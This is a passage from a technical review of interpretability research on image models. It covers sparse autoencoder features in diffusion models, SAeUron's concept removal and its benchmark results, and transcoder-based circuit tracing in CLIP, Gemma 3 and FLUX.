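| mid.0 | Unclear, possibly abstract relations | Subtle | 2.1 |
| up.0.0 | Local detail | Change small parts, if they fit the context | 2.7 |
| up.0.1 | Colour, texture and style | Recolour or relight a region | 4.7 |

The ratios are correct only if the paper's table lists the active region first. The table's caption gives the opposite order, but that would contradict the paper's text, which describes the effects of the last two blocks as local.

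In a picture of a sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue, suppressing one down.2.1 feature removed the strings of lights and suppressing another removed people in the background. Features from up.0.1 changed the light, the shadows and the colour of the fur. Activating up.0.1 features alone with an empty prompt produced texture-like pictures.

The paper also has evidence beyond these examples. It shows the first and last few features of each dictionary, which amount to a random sample because training starts from random values. It also reports the average CLIP similarity between pictures that strongly activate the same feature. This was between 0.70 and 0.76 depending on the block, compared with 0.65 to 0.67 for neurons, 0.57 for random pictures and 0.89 for pictures from the same prompt.

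For down.2.1, GPT-4o wrote a label for each feature, and the researchers generated images from the 100 prompts closest to that label. The feature was active in some part of the image in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent for a random baseline. The labels are informative, but features were often inactive even in images generated from prompts close to their labels. For the other three blocks, the researchers found GPT-4o's labels unsatisfactory.

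### Scoring the interventions

Surkov and colleagues built a benchmark called RIEBench to score interventions on many pictures. It uses pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same phrase with "bunny" in place of "pig". Both pictures start from the same noise. A segmentation model outlines the pig and the bunny, and the researchers measure each feature's share of the total feature activity in each animal. They rank features by how much larger that share is in the pig than in the bunny. They then generate the bunny again while adding the top pig features and, for this kind of edit, subtracting the top bunny features.

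A good method greatly increases the CLIP similarity between the new picture and the pig prompt while making little visual change to the original bunny picture. LPIPS measures this change, with lower values meaning that the two pictures look more alike.

The benchmark covers nine kinds of edit, with 50 examples each. After checking by hand that the pictures and outlines were correct, the researchers kept 296 of the 450. SAE features gave a better trade-off than neurons or direct steering for eight kinds of edit. The exception was deleting an object, where the edit sometimes moved the object elsewhere in the picture instead of removing it.

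Direct steering, which transfers the whole activation without an SAE, was still highly effective. As the researchers transferred more features, the SAE's results approached those of steering, apart from the reconstruction error. The SAE's practical advantage is therefore finer control, because researchers can transfer only a few features.

Results on RIEBench support only part of the proposed division of labour among the blocks. Most of the features chosen for changes of colour, material, background and style came from up.0.1, and most of those for the other edits came from up.0.0. The composition block, down.2.1, contributed few. A likely reason is that the two pictures in a pair share their starting noise and most of their prompt, so there is little difference in composition to transfer.

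The SAEs also worked without further training in the four-step version of SDXL Turbo and in SD-XL itself. SD-XL uses classifier-free guidance, in which the network runs at every step with the prompt and without it, and the sampler enlarges the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_{\varnothing}+w\,(\epsilon_{c}-\epsilon_{\varnothing}).$$

Suppose a feature shifts the noise prediction by $\delta$, and the guidance scale is $w$. Adding the feature to both the prompted and unprompted runs leaves the difference between them unchanged, so the guided result shifts only by $\delta$. Adding it to the prompted run alone shifts the result by $w\delta$. Adding it to the prompted run and subtracting it from the unprompted run shifts the result by $(2w-1)\delta$, or $9\delta$ for $w=5$. Surkov and colleagues found that this last option works best. A feature that seems to have no effect may therefore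 just have been added in a way that made its effect too small to see.

### FLUX and the problem of dead features

In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) applied SAEs to FLUX, a 12-billion-parameter transformer. They ran its fast version in a single step and worked mainly on layer 18. At first, more than 99 per cent of the features were dead, meaning they almost never activated, but the SAEs still explained over 60 per cent of the variance.

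Many of the SAE's features were dead because a few dozen directions contain most of the variance in FLUX's residual stream. Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. An SAE that ignores the second coordinate loses only 0.01 per cent of the variance, so training does little to make it learn features there. Shabalin and colleagues rescaled the activations so that every direction had the same variance. In the example, ignoring the second coordinate would then lose half the variance. The rescaling reduced the share of dead features to less than 30 per cent.

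The features were scored automatically with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model received pictures with a feature's active regions painted blue, wrote an explanation of the feature, and then judged whether individual pictures matched the explanation. SAE features generally scored higher than MLP neurons, though several neurons scored extremely well.

A second method, ITDA, builds its dictionary from actual activations instead of training one. Shabalin and colleagues found that it scored about the same as the SAEs, even though on inspection its features mostly concerned colours, textures and regions, while the SAE features more often concerned objects such as hats and faces. They also suspect that their scorer may pick up simple properties such as colour, which would give a feature a good score for an incomplete explanation.

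Steering worked only when the prompt already suited the feature. A feature for anime style changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Steering at all seven steps produced visible faults, so the researchers steered only at the first five. Suppressing features removed only small details. These limits may be partly due to where the researchers intervened. Surkov and colleagues also trained an SAE on layer 18, but they added each feature to the output of every layer from that one on. They showed clear effects, though only in selected examples.

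### Composition early, style in the middle

*Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) studies Stable Diffusion 1.4 over 50 steps, because single-step generation cannot show how a picture develops. The researchers trained separate SAEs for three U-Net blocks at the beginning, middle and end of generation.

Image-recognition software outlined and named the objects in many finished pictures, and a feature received an object's name only if its active region overlapped sufficiently with the object's outline. This avoided labels written by language models, which can miscount or invent objects and are usually based on only a few dozen pictures per feature. The resulting labels are easier to check, but they can name only what the software recognises, so a feature for lighting or mood would get a list of objects.

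With these labels, the researchers could use activations from the first step to predict where the objects in a prompt would appear, even though the model's estimate of the final picture contains nothing recognisable at that point. The layout is predictable in principle, because the prompt and the starting noise largely determine the picture with this kind of sampler. The researchers found that the network has already computed much of the layout after one pass.

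The researchers tested whether they could still change the layout at different stages of generation. For the prompt "An apple in a basket", they added the apple features in one quarter of the grid and subtracted them everywhere else. This moved the apples in the early stage but not in the middle stage. At that point, adding a style feature at every position changed the style and left the composition intact. Near the end, interventions changed only minor textures. Because the SAEs cover only three moments in generation, the experiment does not show exactly when the layout becomes fixed.

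Earlier studies without SAEs found the same order, and in SDXL Turbo's single step it appears across the blocks, from composition to style. This agreement between methods makes the general order credible, but observing when a feature is active gives weaker evidence than an intervention. For example, *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a late feature whose top-activating images all show necklaces on display busts, but the necklace's place in the image was presumably settled much earlier.

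That paper also guards well against hand-picked examples by ranking features with a fixed formula. It shows the top-ranked feature for the early stage and the second-ranked for the middle stage, noting that the top middle-stage feature had a diffuse map.

### Giving the SAE the denoising step

Separate SAEs for each step make it hard to follow a feature over time, since nothing connects a feature in one dictionary with its counterpart in the next. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, trained a single SAE for all steps in each layer of PixArt-α. Before encoding an activation $x$, TIDE adjusts it with a scale $a_t$ and a shift $b_t$ that depend on the step $t$:

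$$x_{\text{mod}}=x\,(1+a_t)+b_t .$$

The adjustment allows the same feature to represent an outline at both noisy and clean steps, even if the activations differ in size and average. On new data, it lowered the squared reconstruction error from 0.0126 to 0.0102, but raised the cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction only from 0.962 to 0.964. A simpler change, training on a random sixteenth of each picture's tokens, had already raised the similarity from 0.935 to 0.962.

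Each dictionary has 73,728 features. If the reported sparsity of 5 per cent is the share of features active at once, about 3,700 are active for each token, compared with 160 in the work of Surkov and colleagues. In that case, the good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features are meaningful, as with the Matryoshka SAE on CLIP.

Huang and colleagues found features for distance, shadow and objects such as an eagle's beak. They took pictures of a chosen concept and looked for matching activity, which shows that the concept is present but not how many of the features a person could interpret. The feature activations changed abruptly at the step where outlines form, which agrees with the results of Tinaz and colleagues. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their edits are not yet as good as those of specialised methods. *SharedSAE* (2026) extends the idea of a common dictionary by using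 one for several U-Net blocks as well as all steps.

### Removing concepts with SAeUron

Concept removal is a more demanding test, because an SAE has to suppress one thing in every picture and leave everything else alone. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, trained one SAE for styles and one for objects, each on a single U-Net block of Stable Diffusion over all 50 steps. To remove a concept $c$, they score every feature $i$ at every step $t$:

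$$s_i(t)=\frac{\mu_i^{c}(t)}{\sum_j\mu_j^{c}(t)}-\frac{\mu_i^{\neg c}(t)}{\sum_j\mu_j^{\neg c}(t)} .$$

Here $\mu_i^{c}$ and $\mu_i^{\neg c}$ are the feature's average activations for prompts with and without the concept, respectively. A feature scores high if it accounts for a large share of the activity only when the concept is present. When a selected feature's activation $f_i$ exceeds its overall average, SAeUron replaces the activation with $\gamma\,\mu_i^{c} f_i$, where $\gamma$ is negative. For example, if $f_i=2$, $\mu_i^{c}=0.5$ and $\gamma=-20$, the new activation is −20.

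One feature and $\gamma=-1$ were enough to remove each style. Objects needed between one and 30 features, with $\gamma$ between −5 and −30, and Cywiński and Deja tuned both numbers for each object. The negative values are essential. In a test on cats, dogs and towers, zeroing as many as 30 features removed the object from fewer than 9 per cent of pictures. The rest of the concept evidently reaches the picture through other features, other blocks or the SAE's reconstruction error, which SAeUron adds back. The method works by pushing the activation away from the concept, so its success does not show that the chosen features contain the whole concept. *SAEmnesia* (2025) adds labels to the training to concentrate each concept in fewer features.

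The main test was *UnlearnCanvas* (2024), a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects. A classifier checks whether the removed concept is gone and whether the others are still recognisable. The table gives the results as percentages. SalUn, EDiff and ESD fine-tune the model, while UCE edits it in closed form.

| Method | Style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept | Average |
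|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 95.8 | 99.1 | 99.4 | 78.8 | 95.5 | 95.6 | 94.0 |
| SalUn | 86.3 | 90.4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 | 92.4 |
| EDiff | 92.4 | 73.9 | 98.9 | 86.7 | 94.0 | 48.5 | 82.4 |
| ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 | 77.6 |
| UCE | 98.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 | 94.3 | 39.4 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

SAeUron has the best average of the ten methods in the full comparison because it does little damage, especially when it removes styles. It ranks only sixth at removing objects. After SAeUron was used to remove "human", the classifier still recognised a human in 91 per cent of the pictures.

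Some severe side effects also do not appear in the averages. Removing cats reduced the recognition of dogs to zero and of rabbits to 3 per cent. Removing fish left frogs recognisable in 11 per cent of pictures and rabbits in 5 per cent. Cywiński and Deja traced part of the overlap between cats and dogs to one feature for animal heads, which SAeUron selects for both during the first ten steps. In later steps, the selected features separate the two animals much better. Being able to find the cause is an advantage over fine-tuning, although they did not fix the problem.

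SAeUron benefits from training on the benchmark's own styles and objects. An SAE trained on only half the styles removed those styles in 99.8 per cent of cases, but unseen styles in only 51 per cent. Removing a new concept may therefore require training a new SAE.

With a suitable SAE, blocking 49 of the 50 styles at once removed them in 99.3 per cent of cases, and the remaining style was still recognisable in 96.7 per cent. Cywiński and Deja also used an attack that searches for five extra tokens to bring a concept back. The attack hardly affected style removal but sharply lowered the score for object removal. They argue that the objects did not really return, because the classifier has to label even an empty scene and sometimes picks the missing object. The CLIP similarity between the pictures and the object's name supports this, as it rose only from 0.233 to 0.240. The forced choice of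 label can also raise the method's score, since a spoiled picture that the classifier mislabels counts as a successful removal.

SAeUron removed nudity far more effectively than abstract concepts. On 4,703 inappropriate prompts, a detector found 743 exposed body parts in the original model's pictures and 18 in those made with SAeUron. An adversarial attack succeeded against SAeUron on 1.4 per cent of 143 prompts, compared with 79.6 per cent against UCE. Across categories such as hate, harassment and violence, however, SAeUron lowered the share of inappropriate pictures only from 46.9 to 44.6 per cent, while UCE lowered it to 33.5. Cywiński and Deja attribute this weaker result to SAeUron's features, which represent visible things such as ears and whiskers.

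SAeUron slows generation by about 2 per cent and, unlike a closed-form edit, offers no protection once the model's weights are public.

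## Transcoders and circuit tracing in vision transformers

Suppressing an SAE feature shows how it affects the output, but not which earlier features activated it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) traced these connections between features in Anthropic's language models. In 2026, several groups adapted the method to models that process images, and *DifFRACT* extended it to diffusion transformers. The method depends on transcoders, which are sparse networks that predict an MLP's output from its input.

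### Why transcoders make connections traceable

SAEs can describe the activations before and after an MLP, but any connection between the two sets of features runs through the MLP's neurons. Suppose one neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(w+v-1)$, where $w$ and $v$ are the strengths of a wheel feature and a window feature. Raising $w$ from 0 to 1 has no effect when $v=0$ but raises the neuron's activation by 1 when $v=1$. The wheel feature's effect on later features therefore varies from image to image. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives an example from text, where patching one input can show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, but not whether English surnames would activate it too.

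A transcoder replaces the whole MLP with sparse features. Each feature has an encoder vector that determines what activates it and a decoder vector that it adds to the token when active. In the example, a "car" feature could receive $w+v$ as its input and become active when that sum exceeds 1. The threshold is part of the feature, and the contributions from wheel and window add up.

The edge from a source feature $s$ to a later target feature $t$ is

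$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\;e_t^{\top}J_{s\to t}\,d_s ,$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s$ its decoder vector and $e_t$ the target's encoder vector. The Jacobian $J_{s\to t}$ measures how a change in the residual stream where the source writes affects the stream where the target reads. Ameisen and colleagues calculate it with the attention weights and normalisation factors frozen at their values for the input, and leave out paths through other MLPs. Everything between the two features is then linear, so a feature's incoming edges add up to its input before the threshold.

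In a residual stream with only two numbers per token, suppose a wheel feature has activation 3 and decoder $(1,\;0.5)$, and a car feature in a later layer has encoder $(0.6,\;0.8)$. If both are on the same patch and the only path between them is the residual stream itself, the Jacobian is the identity. The weight is then $1 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 1$, and the edge is $3 \times 1 = 3$. On another image, where the wheel feature has activation 1, the weight is the same but the edge is 1. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) use such fixed weights in *Circuit Insights* to interpret features without a dataset, but they find that the weights can mislead when a feature depends on context.

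Now suppose the car feature is on the CLS token, and one head assigns 20 per cent of that token's attention to the wheel patch. If the head's matrices turn $(1,\;0.5)$ into $(1,\;1)$, the CLS token receives $(0.2,\;0.2)$ per unit of activation. The weight is $0.12+0.16=0.28$ and the edge is 0.84. Doubling the attention would double the edge, but the graph would not show why the attention had changed.

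Circuit tracing has a serious gap in that it does not explain why a model attends to a particular token. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats "Aunt", the graph shows that the answer "Sally" comes from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. The comparison task of Lepori and colleagues would pose the same problem in vision transformers, since the tokens of one object have to attend to the other before the model can compare them.

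### Cross-layer transcoders and pruning

Ameisen and colleagues mainly used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Its features read from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$\hat y_\ell=\sum_{\ell'\le \ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a_{\ell'} .$$

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for a 12-layer model needs 78 decoder matrices, compared with 12 for per-layer transcoders, but it makes the graphs shorter. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. The per-layer graph included a chain of seven features that all represented Copenhagen. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it may omit steps that the model takes. Ameisen and colleagues point out that Copenhagen and Denmark features seemed to reinforce each other across layers, which the CLT graph does not show.

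Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune the graph, the researchers take the edges' absolute values and scale them so that each node's incoming edges sum to one. If $A$ is the matrix of scaled edges, the total influence of each node on every other, over paths of any length, is

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=(I-A)^{-1}-I .$$

If a wheel feature supplies half of a car feature's input, and the car feature supplies 40 per cent of the output's input, the path through both contributes 20 per cent of the output's input. Pruning to the most influential nodes typically keeps a tenth of them and reduces the explained behaviour by about a fifth.

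A CLT approximates the original model. The largest CLT for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as that model on half of the test prompts. The graphs therefore contain error nodes, which add back whatever the CLT missed. This makes the graph's output exact for the input under study, but the original model may reach that output in another way. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed features in the original model, the effects on later features correlated at 0.72 with the graph's predictions. The predictions were much worse for effects many layers away.

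Later work on language models raises doubts about transcoder features. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 transcoders and found that many active features in late layers closely match single MLP neurons. The other features vary more between training runs. If the same is true of image models, part of a circuit could consist of ordinary neurons, and a transcoder from another training run might not contain the rest.

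### Replacing CLIP's MLPs

In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues trained CLTs on two versions of CLIP, with 12,288 features per layer, of which 128 are active per token in the main version. They then replaced the MLPs in several layers at once and measured how often CLIP still chose the right category. The table gives this accuracy in per cent for ViT-B/32, with layers numbered from 0 to 11.

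| MLPs replaced | CIFAR-100 | COCO | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.65 | 43.12 | 80.42 |
| All layers, CLS token only | 61.74 | 43.36 | 80.86 |
| Layers 10–11, all tokens | 61.20 | 43.10 | 80.58 |
| Layers 7–11, all tokens | 62.08 | 43.10 | 80.44 |
| Layers 3–11, all tokens | 54.84 | 41.34 | 75.36 |
| All layers, all tokens | 51.12 | 39.12 | 68.90 |
| All layers, all tokens, per-layer transcoders | 53.89 | 39.54 | 70.10 |

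Accuracy falls in the lower rows because errors build up. During training, every layer of the CLT receives activations from the unmodified CLIP. In the test, the imperfect output of layer 0 alters the input to layer 1, whose encoder may then activate different features and add its own error. Attention also spreads each patch's errors to other patches. Per-layer transcoders face the same problem and did slightly better on all three datasets, so the CLT's extra decoders brought no advantage here.

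Late layers are easy to replace partly because their patch tokens have little effect on the model's prediction. The patch tokens of layer 11 cannot affect it, and replacing them left accuracy on CIFAR-100 unchanged at 61.65 per cent. Those of layer 10 can affect it only through the one remaining attention step.

The result for the CLS token is also less impressive than it looks, because the patches still go through the original MLPs and attention carries correct information from them to the CLS token in every layer. Gandelsman and colleagues found that replacing all the MLPs' direct contributions with their averages in a larger CLIP lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. A crude substitute might therefore have done almost as well as the CLT, and the average MLP output would be a useful baseline for comparison. Individual predictions can also change while overall accuracy stays stable. Replacing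 only the CLS token's MLPs changed 10.4 per cent of CIFAR-100 predictions, and replacing only the patches' MLPs changed 35.2 per cent.

Smaller patches helped: with all MLPs replaced for all tokens, ViT-B/16 lost 3.4 points on ImageNet-100, compared with 11.5 for ViT-B/32. Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest that 32-pixel patches are harder to approximate because each token holds more information. A CLT with learned activation thresholds instead of a fixed number of active features lost only 1.2 points. They trained a separate CLT for each dataset, so it is unclear how well any of them would work on unfamiliar kinds of images.

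### Which layers get the credit

A CLT writes every MLP output as a sum of contributions from earlier layers. If $c_{i\to j}$ is the part of layer $j$'s output that comes from features in layer $i$, the credit of layer $i$ is

$$C_{i\to j}=\operatorname{mean}\frac{c_{i\to j}\cdot\hat y_j}{\|\hat y_j\|^2},$$

averaged over images and tokens. The credits for one output add up to 1, and a layer whose contribution opposes the total gets a negative credit.

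For patch tokens, most of the credit goes to the current layer, with a little going to neighbouring layers and to layer 0. For the CLS token, the credit is spread over many layers, and some early layers receive as much as the current layer or more. Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest this may be why the CLS token is so easy to replace, since no single layer's error matters much. However, a good replacement evidently does not need this spread, because per-layer transcoders, which use only features from the current layer, also kept the CLS token's accuracy within 0.3 points of the original.

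The spread may also come from the CLT's design. Its formula has no constant term, so features must also supply the part of an MLP's output that is the same for every image. In the first layers, the CLS token contains little information about the image, and features there could serve as that constant, receiving credit without carrying any information about the image. Subtracting the average output before calculating the credits would test this.

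The researchers tested the credit assigned to each layer by removing layers' contributions to the last MLP's output. On ImageNet-100, leaving out the layer with the most credit lowered accuracy from 80.54 to 74.94 per cent, while keeping only the top four layers left it at 80.56. On CIFAR-100, the two tests gave nearly the same result. Accuracy was 61.31 per cent with the full sum of contributions, 59.68 without the top layer and 59.96 with only the top four. The study assigns credit to whole layers, so it does not trace a circuit from one feature to another.

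### Recognising "angry" by its flames

Ding and colleagues studied how CLIP and DINOv2 recognise abstract concepts such as anger, which has no shape but which people readily see in a face with flames. Words for such concepts are much rarer than concrete words in the captions that CLIP learns from. The researchers hypothesise that the model uses metonymic grounding, in which it first recognises something concrete that stands for the concept, such as fire for anger.

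The researchers chose 1,355 words that people rate as fairly abstract but easy to picture, and collected 269,610 icons for them. A language model listed the concrete things, visual properties and written words in each icon. For the circuit analysis, the researchers used 1,000 icons without the concept's name, 1,000 that consist mainly of the written name and 1,000 that combine the name with a picture. CLIP's top prediction was correct for 74.3 per cent of these icons.

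Ding and colleagues trained a transcoder with 49,152 features for each layer, then traced positive edges backwards from the concept's score. They give the score a value of 1, called its MassFlow, and each node divides its MassFlow among its inputs in proportion to their edge weights. For example, a node with a MassFlow of 0.4 and incoming edge weights of 3 and 1 passes on 0.3 and 0.1. The average circuit contains 162 features. One example path leads through a feature labelled "snowflake, white" to "merry".

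Colours, shapes and other visual properties had the largest share of MassFlow throughout CLIP, but the shares of objects, abstract ideas and writing grew with depth. On some paths, the feature labels were closest in meaning to the final concept early on, and on some others they moved away from it and then came back.

CLIP processed icons with written words through a different route, which led from features for visual properties to features for text. For example, one path ran from "black, stroke" through "cartoon, bright" and "font" to "bang". The route was much weaker in DINOv2, which was trained without captions. This is consistent with Hufe and colleagues' finding that CLIP has attention heads for written words.

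The labels of individual features are less reliable. Ding and colleagues labelled each feature with words whose presence in the icons correlates with its activation, but allowed only words that apply to the icon being analysed. A feature that responds to both red and circles is therefore labelled only "red" in a red icon without circles, and even a meaningless feature gets a label that fits the icon.

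Human judges examined 300 links between a label and the final concept. Where a majority agreed, 74.6 per cent of the links had a specific relation to the concept, compared with 22.9 per cent for mismatched concepts. But the candidate words came from icons of the concept, so many would have fitted the concept without any tracing. A fairer comparison would use words from the same icon with little MassFlow.

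Ding and colleagues also use simpler edges than Ameisen and colleagues. They derive each edge's weight as just the product of decoder and encoder, like the direct path in the wheel example. Their graphs therefore leave out attention, although only attention can carry information about a flame from its patch to the CLS token.

### Disrupting and restoring the circuits

To test the circuits, Ding and colleagues added random noise to the features on the paths with the most flow. When these features accounted for half of the MassFlow, noise at the third of four strengths reduced the probability of the correct concept by a factor of about seven. At the highest strength, noise reduced it by a factor of about four when the features accounted for 10 per cent of the MassFlow, and thirty when they accounted for 90 per cent. Adding the same noise to an equal number of features outside the circuit changed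 the probability by less than 1 per cent.

The circuit features clearly matter, but comparing them with features outside the circuit is a lenient test, because most of those are inactive on a given icon. Features with similar activations would make a stricter control. The noise also affected colours, shapes and objects together, so the role of the concrete intermediates is still unclear. A more direct test of metonymic grounding would suppress only the fire features and check whether "angry" becomes less likely for icons with flames but not for icons with a frown.

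In a second experiment, the researchers kept the circuit and ablated everything else. The concept's score was no better than with a random circuit of the same size. They then restored other features, starting with the most active. Restoring 3 per cent of these features brought the score back to 50 per cent of its original value, and restoring 4 per cent brought it to 98 per cent. With a random circuit, the score was still below 25 per cent when 4 per cent were restored. The circuit is therefore necessary for the prediction but far from sufficient.

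Ding and colleagues describe the additional features as a small complement. But if the percentage refers to all 589,824 features in the 12 layers, 4 per cent is about 23,600 features, compared with 162 in the average circuit. Only about 5 per cent of all features, or 29,500, are active on a typical icon, so the researchers would have had to restore about four fifths of the active features to recover the prediction.

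### How sparse 1,024 features are

Each of these transcoders keeps 1,024 features active per token, or 2 per cent of its dictionary. But a token has only 768 numbers, so a good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features are meaningful, as with the Matryoshka SAE on CLIP. Ding and colleagues' limit applies to each layer separately, so one token can activate 12,288 features in the whole model. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for active features in the low hundreds per token because their graphs were interpretable in that range. Their largest CLTs averaged 88 for the test model and 235 for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

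Reconstructing a single layer hardly requires as many active features as Ding and colleagues used. The CLTs of Chatzoudis and colleagues explained about 90 per cent of the variance in ViT-B/32 with 128 active features per layer, while Ding and colleagues' transcoders explained 92 per cent with eight times as many. The comparison is rough, since a CLT can also use features from earlier layers, and Ding and colleagues trained on photographs but tested on icons. The denser transcoders had an advantage when errors could build up across layers. Replacing all 12 MLPs with them lowered CLIP's accuracy on the icons only from 74.3 to 72.9 per cent.

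The features are also less local than one might expect. If 5 per cent of the dictionary is active somewhere on an icon, about 2,460 features are active per layer. Each of the 50 tokens activates 1,024 of them, so the average active feature covers about 20 tokens, or two fifths of the picture. Plain backgrounds may account for much of this, because many of their patches look alike. Still, a feature this widespread is unlikely to represent a detail such as a single flame.

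A circuit of 162 features is small enough to read, but it contains only about half a per cent of the features active on the icon. It is small because it includes only paths with high MassFlow, so its size is weak evidence of how sparse the model's own computation is.

### Visual features in Gemma 3

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, used much sparser transcoders, with 48 features active for each token of 2,560 numbers. They studied Gemma 3 4B, a Google model that answers questions about pictures. Its vision transformer turns a picture into 256 tokens, which a 34-layer language model processes together with the text. The transcoders cover only the language model, so the graphs begin with the image tokens and do not explain how the vision transformer computed them.

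Features that combine an object's appearance with its verbal meaning appeared only from about layer 20 onward. In earlier layers, many features grouped things by appearance. A picture of a sea otter strongly activated a feature for sea lions, and a picture of Mars activated features for space shuttles. To test the circuit for Mars, the researchers suppressed its visual features in the middle layers and activated those from the circuit for Earth. The later features and the model's answer changed to Earth. They ran this test on the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs, so the result is weaker evidence about the original Gemma.

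The circuits also suggest why Gemma made the common mistake of answering "5" when shown a hand with six fingers. In the graph, a visual feature for hands activated features for the number five, and the researchers found no feature for six. They suspect that the vision transformer did not represent the extra finger clearly enough, but testing that would require tracing the vision transformer too.

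Yang and colleagues grouped and labelled the features by hand. Computing the example images for one graph of about 1,000 features took 20 hours on a high-end GPU. Many visual features in the graphs were near-duplicates. The researchers think that cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), which libraries such as *CLT-Forge* (2026) can train, might reduce this duplication. In CLIP, however, patch tokens made little use of features from other layers, so a CLT may merge fewer features for images than it does for text.

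## Circuit tracing in the image generator FLUX

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traces circuits in FLUX.1 schnell, an image generator, whereas Yang and colleagues traced them in a model that answers questions about pictures. FLUX.1 schnell is a fast version of FLUX that needs only four denoising steps. Its first 19 blocks are double-stream blocks, in which text tokens and image tokens have separate MLPs and exchange information only through a shared attention step. The other 38 are single-stream blocks, which process both kinds of token with the same weights.

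### One graph for one feature

The researchers trained one transcoder per stream for each of the first 16 blocks, 32 in all, with 49,152 features each. Each transcoder adjusts its input according to the denoising step, as TIDE does. This helped mainly in the text stream, which is surprising because the prompt stays the same at every step. Without the adjustment, the text transcoder for block 12 (counting from 0) needed 109 active features per token instead of 23 to reach the same accuracy. The image transcoders they retrained without it did about as well as before.

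On three blocks, the transcoders matched or slightly outperformed equally sparse SAEs at reconstructing the MLPs' outputs. When all 32 transcoders replaced their MLPs at once, FLUX still produced pictures with the same composition and objects, but textures and small details changed. The *DifFRACT* release includes these transcoders, two more for block 18, and six SAEs.

A graph explains one feature at one position and one denoising step, for one prompt. With attention and normalisation held fixed, as in Ameisen and colleagues' method for language models, a single backward pass divides the target's input before the ReLU, $h$, among its sources:

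$$h-b=\sum_{\text{features}}A+\sum_{\text{errors}}A+\sum_{\text{inputs}}A .$$

Each $A$ is one source's contribution, and $b$ collects the constants. The inputs are the noisy image and the encoded prompt as they enter the first block. Since $h$ has a value even when the feature is inactive, a graph can show what keeps a cat feature below its threshold in a picture of a dog.

The researchers repeat the backward pass for the most influential sources, up to 1,000 times, which takes 30 to 60 minutes on a high-end GPU. They then add up each feature's contributions over all positions and remove the weakest nodes and edges. The median graph for an image-stream feature still has 310 nodes and about 16,300 edges, so a person has to group the features before the graph is readable. The graph also covers only a small fraction of the active features, since the image stream of these 16 blocks has 82 or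 more active features per token and over a million feature activations in every step.

### How much the graphs explain

Mazur and colleagues measured how the target's input divides among the sources in 86 graphs. The table gives the average shares in per cent.

| Source | Image-stream targets | Text-stream targets |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 46.1 | 84.1 |
| Error terms | 30.1 | 3.5 |
| Inputs | 11.9 | 5.9 |
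| Lost to thresholds and pruning | 11.9 | 6.5 |

For an image-stream target with $h-b=50$, features would supply about 23 of the 50 and error terms about 15. The error terms combine what the transcoders failed to reconstruct with the contributions of features that the search found but did not trace further back. These shares describe only the last link of each path. If an image-stream source is no better explained than the target, known features account for only about a fifth of the target's input two links back ($0.46^2=0.21$).

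To check the graphs against the original model, the researchers took the 30 most influential features in each graph, removed them one at a time and measured how the others changed. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes averaged 0.68 for image-stream targets and 0.55 for text-stream targets. Ameisen and colleagues had reported 0.72 for a language model in a similar test. The text graphs predict interventions less well than the image graphs, even though they leave less of the target unexplained. The test compares absolute values, so it does not check whether a negative edge really inhibits its target.

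The graphs also omit the last three double-stream blocks and all 38 single-stream blocks. Interventions still pass through those blocks before the image is finished, but the graphs do not show what happens there. This gap is larger in the successor model, FLUX.2 (Black Forest Labs, 2025), which has only eight double-stream blocks and 48 single-stream blocks, according to documentation from the software company Modular.

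### The prompt acts early

To see how the circuits change during generation, the researchers traced 20 image-stream features at each of the four steps. They repeated the analysis on FLUX.1 dev, which has the same architecture but takes 50 steps, and on Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium, which has 24 blocks and takes 40 steps. The table shows the text stream's percentage of the attribution at matching noise levels.

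| Noise level | FLUX.1 schnell | FLUX.1 dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure noise) | 89.9 | 77.9 | 91.5 |
| 0.75 | 28.6 | 19.6 | 69.0 |
| 0.5 | 11.1 | 10.8 | 56.2 |
| 0.25 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 36.1 |

A high share at the start is expected, because the image is still pure noise and only the text specifies what to draw. Later, the unfinished image already reflects the prompt, but each graph takes that image as a given input, so the share can decline without the prompt losing its influence.

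An intervention on schnell supports this reading. The researchers used 12 prompts with cats, with three random seeds each, and suppressed the text stream's cat features in either the first two steps or the last two. Early suppression removed the cat from 26 of 36 images (72.2 per cent), while late suppression removed it from none. This agrees with what Tinaz and colleagues found in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

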